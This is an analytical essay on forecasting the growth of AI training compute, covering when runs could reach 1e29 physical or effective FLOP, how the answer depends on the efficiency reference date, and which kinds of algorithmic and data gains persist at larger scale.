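In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether growth of 4x per year could continue until 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, if a developer was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. For each possible constraint, it estimated the supply available in 2030 and the largest run that supply would allow:

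| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | not applicable | 3e30–1e32 |

The data range is wide because developers generally increase parameters and tokens together, which makes compute rise with roughly the square of the amount of data. A 50-fold uncertainty in tokens becomes an uncertainty of more than 3,000-fold in FLOP. Latency limits training speed because a model processes its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time. Larger batches help only up to a point, so only so much training fits into a few months, however many chips the developer has.

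Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint. Training Llama 3.1 405B required about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected US data centers to have about 30 gigawatts available for AI in 2030. It assumed that the best-supplied company would control a third of this and devote 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one run.

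So far, power has grown faster than this. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If OpenAI meets its own forecast, it will control as much power in 2027 as the best-supplied company would have in 2030 under the 2024 forecast. Much of that capacity will serve users, though, and it won't all be at one site.

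Chips' energy efficiency has also improved faster than Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 forecast. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives an improvement of about 40% per year, compared with 28% in the forecast. Over six years, the faster rate would reduce the power needed for a 2e29 FLOP training run from 6 gigawatts to about 3.

Chip supply is growing quickly too. By the end of 2025, the world's AI companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Quarterly sales double every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 780 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The training run in the 2024 forecast's central estimate, 9e29 FLOP on 100 million H100-equivalents, would need about an eighth of that stock.

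Money now looks like a more serious constraint than power or chips, though perhaps not an immediate one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x. These totals include the cost of serving users, so they don't measure training alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops compute growth at the leading companies.

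In the longer term, OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to sustain their compute growth because it has relied on taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. They had perhaps 15–20% at the end of 2025. You calculates that if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry.

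Sustaining 4x growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Annual investment in AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026, or nearly 1% of world output. You thinks further growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Greenblatt also expects a slowdown, perhaps by around 2029, because of limited investment or chip factory capacity.

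### When physical compute alone reaches 1e29 FLOP

A run of 1e29 FLOP is 200 times larger than Grok 4. The time needed to grow by that factor is ln 200 / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. Counting from July 2025:

| Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6x | 3.0 | mid-2028 |
| 5x | 3.3 | late 2028 |
| 4x | 3.8 | spring 2029 |
| 3.5x | 4.2 | autumn 2029 |
| 2.4x | 6.1 | summer 2031 |

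The last row shows what happens if runs stop getting longer and developers don't expand their clusters any faster. All the dates assume that growth continued after Grok 4. If the largest run in September 2026 was still 5e26 FLOP, training compute growing 4x per year from then would reach 1e29 FLOP in mid-2030.

The leading companies seem able to afford such a run. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would cost about $98 billion. If FLOP per dollar improves by 1.35x to 1.49x per year, the cost would fall to between $20 billion and $40 billion by late 2028 or spring 2029. In late 2026, Anthropic was already spending almost $40 billion a year on compute.

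Assembling enough chips for one run may be harder. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, completing 1e29 FLOP in nine months would take about 10.6 million H100-equivalents. The largest known data center in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, about when the run would have to start in order to finish in late 2028. The developer would need nearly three sites of that size, or about one and a half if it trained entirely at 8-bit precision.

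## Does 2.5x per year bring 1e29 effective FLOP by 2025?

In 2023, Greg Colbourn and Matthew Barnett argued online about how soon a training run could reach 1e29 FLOP. Colbourn, who wanted urgent regulation of AI, thought the world already had enough chips for such a run and that ordinary trends would lead to one by 2027. Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought this was much too soon for physical compute, but not necessarily for effective compute. If efficiency gains are counted from GPT-4, the trends they discussed don't reach 1e29 effective FLOP by 2025. With physical compute growing 4.2x per year and efficiency improving 2.5x per year, they reach it during 2026. The largest known run of 2025 fell short by a factor of about 24.

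### Pooling the world's chips

Colbourn took an estimate from Barnett's own work that all the world's AI chips could together perform about 1e22 FLOP per second. Running them for 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, gives 1e22 × 1e7 = 1e29 FLOP of physical compute, which is 5,000 times what GPT-4 used. Colbourn then allowed for a single buyer driving up prices before getting more than about a tenth of the chips. He thought a run of 1e28 FLOP was still possible within the year for around $10 billion.

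He then added three orders of magnitude for better algorithms, assuming that algorithmic progress keeps pace with compute and that a model trained on 1e28 FLOP would help find the improvements. This brought his total to 1e31 effective FLOP, which he thought anyone rich enough could get.

Barnett replied that 1e22 was very generous, because it included every AI chip ever sold and credited each H100 with 4e15 FLOP/s, which he thought was more than twice the true speed. He guessed that one actor, even the US government, could gather at most 30% of existing hardware, and that companies would keep much of theirs to serve users. His central estimate for a single actor was 1e20 FLOP/s, or perhaps 1e21 for the US government if it suddenly treated AI as a global priority. Over 10 million seconds, those speeds give 1e27 and 1e28 FLOP, even if the chips never sit idle. He considered a physical run of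 1e29 FLOP within four years implausible at any level of spending, because chip production would first have to expand greatly.

Later figures support him. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. At a 16-bit speed of 1e15 FLOP/s each, that comes to 1.5e22 FLOP/s, so the world probably reached Colbourn's starting figure only in 2025. At 40% utilization, the whole stock would complete 6e28 FLOP in 10 million seconds and take more than six months to reach 1e29. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time. But no developer controls close to the whole stock, and Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

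If anything, Barnett's estimate for one actor was a little early too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 1e20 FLOP/s, and xAI is thought to have used roughly that many for Grok 3, which came out almost two years after the exchange.

Barnett also doubted that any developer would want to jump straight from 2e25 to 1e28 FLOP, because that would risk billions of dollars on a run that might fail. He expected compute to grow closer to tenfold each year. Developers do seem cautious in this way. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, describes smaller experiments as essential before a long pre-training run, because "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

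This caution also counts against the three free orders of magnitude. Barnett argued that better algorithms come either from experiments or from ideas that only work at larger scale. One enormous training run provides few experiments, and its developer would probably use a proven algorithm rather than risk a new one. I think he was right as far as the projection formula is concerned, because the efficiency multiplier grows as researchers do more work, and a developer can't get several years of that growth at once by buying more chips.

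### Extending the trends to 2027

Colbourn also reached 1e29 using the growth rates Epoch AI published at the time, 4.2x per year for physical compute and 2.5x for efficiency. He started from 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2022. Five years at 4.2x multiplies that by about 1,300, giving 2.6e28 physical FLOP in 2027, roughly a quarter of 1e29. He concluded that better algorithms would raise the total to 1e29 or even 1e30.

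His own inputs give a higher figure. Five years of 2.5x annual efficiency gains multiply to a factor of 98, so the 2027 run would equal 2.6e30 effective FLOP relative to 2022 algorithms, and effective compute would pass 1e29 in 2026. Physical compute alone would not reach 1e29 until 2028.

Barnett replied that he meant physical FLOP when he called 1e29 implausible. His view on effective FLOP was fairly close to Colbourn's. His median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world economy, was 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. But he gave perhaps a 15% chance that 1e29 would be enough, so he accepted that someone might train such a system in 2027.

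They still disagreed about the growth of physical compute. Barnett wouldn't have been very surprised to see growth of 4.2x per year continue for another four years, but he pointed out that the largest run had grown more slowly, from about 3e23 FLOP in 2017 to 2e25 in 2023. He put this at 0.33 orders of magnitude per year, or 2.1x. At that rate, with an efficiency gain of 2.5x per year, the largest run would not reach 1e29 effective FLOP until spring 2028.

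After reading more about the capacity of chip factories, Barnett became somewhat more open to a training run of 1e28 physical FLOP before 2026. The largest known run by that date used one-twentieth of that.

### Projecting forward from GPT-4

With GPT-4 as both the starting run and the reference for efficiency, the target requires growth by a factor of 1e29 / 2e25 = 5,000. At 4.2 × 2.5 = 10.5x per year, the arithmetic is:

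ln 5,000 / ln 10.5 = 8.52 / 2.35 ≈ 3.6 years

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If the projection starts at the end of training, effective compute is about 6e28 at the end of 2025, less than a factor of two short of the target, and reaches 1e29 in spring 2026. If it starts at the release, effective compute is about 1.4e28 at the end of 2025, a factor of seven short, and reaches 1e29 in autumn 2026.

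The release date is better for comparing GPT-4 with later models, since developers announce release dates but rarely say when training finished. Using the end of training for GPT-4 and the release date for later models would credit them with several extra months of progress.

A published projection with slightly faster growth gives nearly the same answer. Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) attributed recent progress to more computing power and better algorithms. Its publisher, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, updated the argument in October 2026 in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* In the update, training compute grows 4x per year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, for a combined 12x. The article also describes the efficiency trend as a tenfold improvement every two years, which is close to the same rate at 3.2x per year.

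The article links to a simple spreadsheet model, apparently Todd's own, with GPT-4 in 2023 as its baseline. Multiplying 2e25 FLOP by each yearly rate gives:

| Year | Effective FLOP at 10.5x (arithmetic) | Effective FLOP at 12x (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0e25 | 2.0e25 |
| 2024 | 2.1e26 | 2.4e26 |
| 2025 | 2.2e27 | 2.9e27 |
| 2026 | 2.3e28 | 3.5e28 |
| 2027 | 2.4e29 | 4.1e29 |
| 2028 | 2.6e30 | 5.0e30 |

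If growth is counted in whole years, both projections first exceed 1e29 in 2027. If it is counted continuously from GPT-4's release, the 12x projection passes 1e29 in August 2026, about two months before the other. The 12x projection's figure for 2025 is still 35 times too low.

Effective compute would reach 1e29 FLOP by the end of 2025 if it kept growing after GPT-4 as fast as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. 80,000 Hours estimates that it rose about 300,000-fold between those two models, which OpenAI released about four years apart, so it grew by an average of around 22x per year. At that rate, it would go from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP to 1e29 in 2.8 years, or by December 2025. But with efficiency improving 2.5x per year, physical compute would have had to grow almost 9x per year, about twice as fast as its longer-term trend.

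### What happened in 2025

In a survey from around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 1e25 FLOP. Only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 1e26. Grok 4 followed in July. The next table applies a gain of 2.5x per year, counted from GPT-4's release, to the largest runs of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it uses the hardware-based figure of 3e26 FLOP.

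| Model | Release | Physical FLOP | Multiplier (arithmetic) | Effective FLOP (arithmetic) | Times short of 1e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 5.9 | 2.7e27 | 37 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3e26 | 6.0 | 1.8e27 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 7.4 | 1.1e27 | 90 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 8.4 | 4.2e27 | 24 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, wouldn't change the picture, because Epoch AI thinks its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

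The forward projection gives 4.7e27 effective FLOP for July 2025, close to the 4.2e27 calculated for Grok 4. On this trend, 2025 was too early to expect 1e29. The close match doesn't test whether 2.5x is the right rate, because both figures use that multiplier. It only shows that physical compute grew about as expected, to an estimated 5e26 FLOP against a projected 5.6e26.

An error in the estimate for Grok 4 is very unlikely to close the gap. Epoch AI warns that its figures rely largely on vague public statements from xAI, so they could be far off. But it estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A run 24 times larger on the same hardware would have cost nearly $12 billion, used 7,400 gigawatt-hours, and kept about 670,000 H100s busy for a year.

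A training run of Grok 4's size would have needed an efficiency multiplier of 200 to reach 1e29 effective FLOP by July 2025. Efficiency would have had to improve by nearly 10x per year after GPT-4's release, about four times the central rate that Erdil and Besiroglu found for image models.

A gain of 2.5x per year gives a multiplier of 13 by the end of 2025, so reaching 1e29 effective FLOP would have required a training run of about 8e27 physical FLOP, 16 times Grok 4's total. Epoch AI has no numerical estimate for some important models of that year, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and one of them may have used more compute than Grok 4. But at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, a run of 8e27 FLOP would have occupied about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for six months, or around a twelfth of all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026. Nothing in the public record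 suggests that any developer trained a model at that scale.

### Was Grok 4 as efficient as the formula assumes?

The formula gives every developer the same multiplier, but xAI may not have had the best methods. According to Transformer, Grok 4's pre-training used more data than that of any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. If xAI's methods were a year behind, Grok 4's effective compute would fall from 4.2e27 to 1.7e27 FLOP.

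It is also unclear how much of the run the multiplier should cover. The studies behind the 2.5x figure measured pre-training or its equivalent in image recognition, but 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to a majority. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, the formula strictly applies only to the other half, which would leave 2.1e27 effective FLOP of pre-training, about 1/48 of the target.

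Grok 4 stays below 1e29 effective FLOP even with a generous allowance for the gains from reinforcement learning, which the formula arguably undercounts. Applying Epoch AI's rough estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training compute on top of the ordinary multiplier would raise Grok 4 to 4.2e28, less than half of 1e29.

### Has anyone reached 1e29 since?

The projection's own date, autumn 2026, is harder to check. By then the multiplier is about 28, so the target requires a physical run of 3.6e27 FLOP, seven times the size of Grok 4. A developer could have completed a run that large. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic's Mythos scored well above trend on a combination of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a significantly larger pre-training run. But it also says that pre-training has been scaling somewhat more slowly than before, as developers turned to newer ways of improving their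 models.

These observations can't settle the question because no compute figure has been published for any leading 2026 model. If no training run had used more compute than Grok 4's, a new run of 5e26 FLOP with the methods of autumn 2026 would count as only 1.4e28 effective FLOP.

### How the answer depends on the reference date

All these results measure efficiency from GPT-4. Someone who measures it from an earlier date can truthfully report a much larger number for the same run. At 2.5x per year, Grok 4 comes out as follows:

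| Reference date | Multiplier by July 2025 (arithmetic) | Grok 4's effective FLOP (arithmetic) | At least 1e29? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017, first transformer paper | 1,600 | 8.1e29 | yes |
| February 2019, GPT-2 | 350 | 1.8e29 | yes |
| June 2020, GPT-3 | 108 | 5.4e28 | no |
| August 2022, end of GPT-4's training | 14 | 7.1e27 | no |
| March 2023, GPT-4's release | 8.4 | 4.2e27 | no |

The answer changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. More precisely, a multiplier of 200 takes ln 200 / ln a years to build up, where a is the yearly efficiency gain. Counting back from Grok 4's release gives the latest reference date for which the claim is true:

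| Efficiency gain per year | Years to reach 200x (arithmetic) | Latest reference date (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 10.0 | mid-2015 |
| 2.5x | 5.8 | autumn 2019 |
| 3x | 4.8 | autumn 2020 |
| 4x | 3.8 | autumn 2021 |
| 6x | 3.0 | summer 2022 |

At 2.5x per year, the claim holds only if the reference date is autumn 2019 or earlier. If a developer repeated Grok 4's run at the end of 2025 with the methods available by then, the reference date could be as late as spring 2020. The end of GPT-4's training comes close to working as a reference date only at about 6x per year.

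In 2023, Barnett stated his estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI in "2023 FLOP". He counted each as about two 2022 FLOP so that readers could compare his estimate with a model that used 2022 FLOP.

An earlier reference date also raises the figure for GPT-4. Relative to the methods of autumn 2019, GPT-4 used about 4.8e26 effective FLOP, so 1e29 is a 210-fold increase, compared with 5,000-fold relative to the methods available at its release. Grok 4 used 25 times GPT-4's physical compute and, assuming gains of 2.5x per year, its methods were 8.4 times as efficient. Its effective compute was therefore about 210 times GPT-4's, regardless of the reference date.

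## What are the gains made of, and do they hold at larger scale?

Most of the efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023 probably came from switching from an older network design to the transformer and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, and developers can make each only once. Gundlach and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding that other well-known innovations of the period save surprisingly little compute. If they are right, the efficiency multiplier depends on compute as well as time, and past rates partly reflect how fast training runs were growing.

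### Removing one innovation at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated their 22,000-fold gain using a regression on published results, a method that can't show which techniques were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out with ablation experiments on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

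| Change | What the newer method does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block of the network, not after | rescales the numbers entering a block, which keeps training stable | 1.87x |
| SGD to AdamW optimizer | adapts the size of each training step separately for every parameter | 1.67x |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | marks a token's position by rotating its internal representation | 1.44x |
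| GeLU to SwiGLU activation | lets one signal in a layer control how much of another passes through | 1.17x |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | rescales numbers without first subtracting their average | 1.09x |
| Older learning-rate schedules to cosine decay | shrinks the training steps along a smooth curve | under 1.05x |

None of these changes halves the compute needed, and their benefits overlap. The team also built a "retro" transformer that combined the older activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. (Individual training runs, rather than fitted trends, give 2.7x.) The old components probably worked well together, so swapping one into a modern model does more damage than using it alongside the others.

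The pre-transformer baseline was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that carries forward a running summary of the text. A transformer instead lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 1e15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers. They used 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. They added a factor of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialized subnetworks. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9x gives about 76x. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 290 times larger.

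### Comparing LSTMs and transformers at several scales

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. For the LSTM and the retro transformer, the fits are:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. The modern transformer's exponent, 0.093, is close to the retro version's 0.089, so the smaller innovations barely changed how performance scales.

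Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C:

multiplier ≈ C^k / 13,000, where k = 0.089/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.328

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute an LSTM needs (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 1e15 | 6.5x |
| 1e17 | 29x |
| 1e19 | 130x |
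| 1.3e22 | 1,400x |
| 2.1e25 (GPT-4) | 16,000x |

Only the first two rows are near the range of the experiments. The LSTM runs all used less than about 1e17 FLOP, so the other rows are extrapolations.

The balance between model size and data also matters more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most additional compute on making models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice with the constant ratio of data to parameters described earlier, called Chinchilla scaling after the model that tested it. Using Hoffmann's scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two methods perform about equally well at 1e20 FLOP. At 1.3e22 FLOP, the newer method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and in very large runs this factor grows roughly with the square root of compute.

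### How much of the 22,000-fold gain this explains

The team takes 1.3e22 FLOP as the typical scale of a notable training run in 2023. At that scale, they attribute 352x to the transformer, 3.7x to the better balance of model size and training data, and 2.6x to everything else. These gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x per year over eleven years. Measured in orders of magnitude, 72% of the total gain comes from the transformer and 16% from the balance of size and data.

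Better data, tokenizers and untested innovations could plausibly account for the remaining 6.5-fold gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate, but the total is too uncertain for the gap to mean much. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930x. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves held fixed where the team has measurements.

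In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of the measured progress but criticizes the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, because the scale dependence could itself change with scale. The experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that a more thorough search for good training settings might have made the LSTM scale better.

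Earlier evidence is mixed. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scale better than LSTMs on speech, while Bansal and colleagues found little difference in how translation models of various designs improve with more data. The direction of the result seems plausible, but 352x is only a rough estimate.

### Newer methods don't all scale the same way

Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x gain, but its gain may also depend on scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts over an ordinary transformer grows with compute. At 1e22 FLOP, the law predicts a gain of more than 7x for a model that activates 3.1% of its parameters at a time. However, the theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for both designs when it counts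 only active parameters, which implies that extra experts mainly provide a constant gain.

This disagreement matters for projections from GPT-4 because the change is still under way. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and Kimi K2, from 2025, has 384. If the gain grows with scale, developers will get more from this method as their training runs get larger.

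Other gains shrink at larger scale. Muon is an optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, and early reports credited it with twice the efficiency of AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that some of these comparisons had put AdamW at a disadvantage, for example by giving it an unusually low learning rate. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), measured a gain of about 10% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version of Muon kept a gain of 20–30%, which grew with longer training. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), standard Muon's advantage in pre-training loss also narrowed as models got larger.

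Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can hide the value of a method like the transformer or exaggerate the value of one like Muon.

### What this does to the projection

If some gains grow with scale, the multiplier A(t) in the basic formula becomes:

A(C, t) = b^(t − t_ref) × (C / C_ref)^k

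Here b is the yearly gain from new methods at fixed compute, C_ref is the compute of a reference run, and k is how quickly the scale-dependent gain grows with compute. If physical compute grows by a factor of g each year, the multiplier grows by a factor of b × g^k and effective compute by a factor of b × g^(1+k).

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that is twice as efficient as its predecessor at 1e15 FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 1e25. The gain grows 500-fold over ten orders of magnitude of compute, so k = log10(500)/10 ≈ 0.27. A developer who adopted this algorithm and increased compute 4.2x per year would see an apparent efficiency gain of 4.2^0.27 ≈ 1.5x per year, even without ever improving the algorithm.

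The fitted exponent for transformers and LSTMs is a little larger, at 0.328, which gives a gain of about 1.6x per year. Gundlach and colleagues find nearly the same gain, 63% per year, when they compare modern transformers with LSTMs, but zero gain when they compare modern transformers with ordinary ones.

Suppose a measured gain of 2.5x per year includes 1.47x from the scale effect in Forethought's example. New methods then contribute only 2.5/1.47 ≈ 1.7x, and a slowdown in compute growth also slows the growth of the multiplier:

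| Growth in physical compute per year | Growth in effective compute if the multiplier depends only on time (arithmetic) | Growth if it also depends on compute (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2x | 10.5x | 10.5x |
| 2x | 5.0x | 4.1x |
| none | 2.5x | 1.7x |

The two formulas agree if compute keeps growing as it did in the past, but diverge if that growth slows. Forethought makes a similar comparison using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even this smaller gain came mostly from the switch to transformers.

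The choice of reference date also matters more. GPT-4's developers already had the transformer and the Chinchilla result. A projection that measures efficiency from GPT-4 shouldn't count the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs, because the old and new methods in that comparison both use the transformer. If the proper rate is 1.7x per year rather than 2.5x, Grok 4's multiplier falls from 8.4 to 3.4. The run would then count as 1.7e27 effective FLOP, short of 1e29 by a factor of about 58 rather than 24.

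However, the published rates may not need this correction. The 2.5x figure comes from image recognition, and Gundlach and colleagues tested only language models. For the language estimate, a commenter on a post by Steven Byrnes (discussed below) points out that Ho and colleagues' data include models from different years with similar compute. If methods hadn't improved after 2018, the regression should have found no progress among those models. But newer models also tended to be larger, so the regression may not have separated the effect of better methods from the effect of size. The reduction to 1.7x is best treated as a plausible correction of uncertain size.

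### Which gains can happen again?

A forecast needs to know which gains developers can repeat. The main kinds differ a good deal in this respect:

| Kind of gain | Estimated size | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture (LSTM to transformer) | 352x at 1.3e22 FLOP | only if someone finds another major design |
| Balance of model size and data | 3.7x at 1.3e22 FLOP | hardly, once the balance is about right |
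| Smaller changes to the training recipe | under 10x since 2018 | yes, but slowly |
| Data quality | 12x from 2019 to 2025, in small models | partly, since filtering draws on a fixed stock of text |
| Distillation | 30x or more for some small models | yes, but only for models behind the frontier |
| Hardware use | mostly under 2x since 2019 | no, because chips can't exceed full use |

The figure of under 10x comes from Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows up to 3x for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5x for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps 2x for methods they left out. The total comes to about 30% per year.

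His first version had put the total at only 3–5x. A commenter objected that the field had produced more than 40 innovations while Gundlach and colleagues had tested six, and listed many from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One of the paper's authors replied that most of these came after 2023, outside the period the paper covers. The largest gain on the commenter's list was Muon's, at about 2x, but later experiments put it at 10–30%. There are more innovations to count, but the list doesn't establish that their combined gain is large.

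Byrnes treats methods for handling long texts as a separate category. Newer forms of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens, need far less memory, and other techniques extend a model trained on short texts to longer ones. He thinks these methods are very important but can't say how much compute they save. Some gains may not count as compute savings in any useful sense, because the older methods couldn't have done the same job with any realistic amount of compute.

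Distillation can produce gains repeatedly because each new frontier model is a better teacher. If one developer distills last year's best model into a model with 100 billion parameters, another might match that model with 40 billion by distilling this year's best model. Byrnes thinks this explains most of the rapid fall in the cost of running models of a given quality. But this is catch-up progress, so it doesn't belong in a projection of the largest training runs.

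### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better training data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. The best direct test is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and Han. They took one published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets. Because the training data varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss.

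With a budget of 1e19 FLOP, the change from 2019 data to 2025 data was worth 12x in compute (1.51x per year), while the change in model recipes was worth 3.7x (1.24x per year). The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to recognize useful text.

The gains from better data may be smaller at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, whereas a large model can learn from both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget has to train on it many times. Forethought cites a paper arguing that it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute.

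Patel and Han also note that most of the collections they tested are different selections from the same web archive, so the gains from better selection have a limit. New data could extend the trend. Leading companies now spend heavily on text written by AI models or paid experts, but Patel and Han didn't test such text, and its value at the frontier is still unknown.

Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' 3x allowance for data. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a few fixed collections of text, and better training data may help less with that than with answering questions about facts and reasoning. The choice of test affects the comparison a lot. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile, which is more varied and includes computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks don't cover code or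 law.

Data may also explain large differences between developers. The commenter who criticized Byrnes cited Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, as evidence of better algorithms, because it needed only about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 used to reach the same score on a commonsense test. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, the older model was ahead by a factor of about ten, which equals two and a half years of progress at 2.5x per year.

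### Better use of hardware

Byrnes first suggested that improvements in how software uses chips might have contributed up to 20x. The same commenter replied with the share of peak speed that large training runs had actually reached:

| Training run | Year | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, one chip) | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 38–43% |
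| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 39% |

The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and there is no clear upward trend. Including GPT-3 would widen the range, since one estimate puts its utilization in 2020 at only about 20%. But even 55% leaves room for less than another doubling. Byrnes largely accepted the point in his revision. Much of engineers' hard work on efficiency only offsets the difficulty of coordinating more and faster chips.

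A projection shouldn't include this work in the efficiency multiplier, because physical compute already reflects utilization. Byrnes suspects that some high estimates count it twice, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x per year. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but an outsider who estimates physical compute by multiplying the number of chips by 60% has already included that gain.

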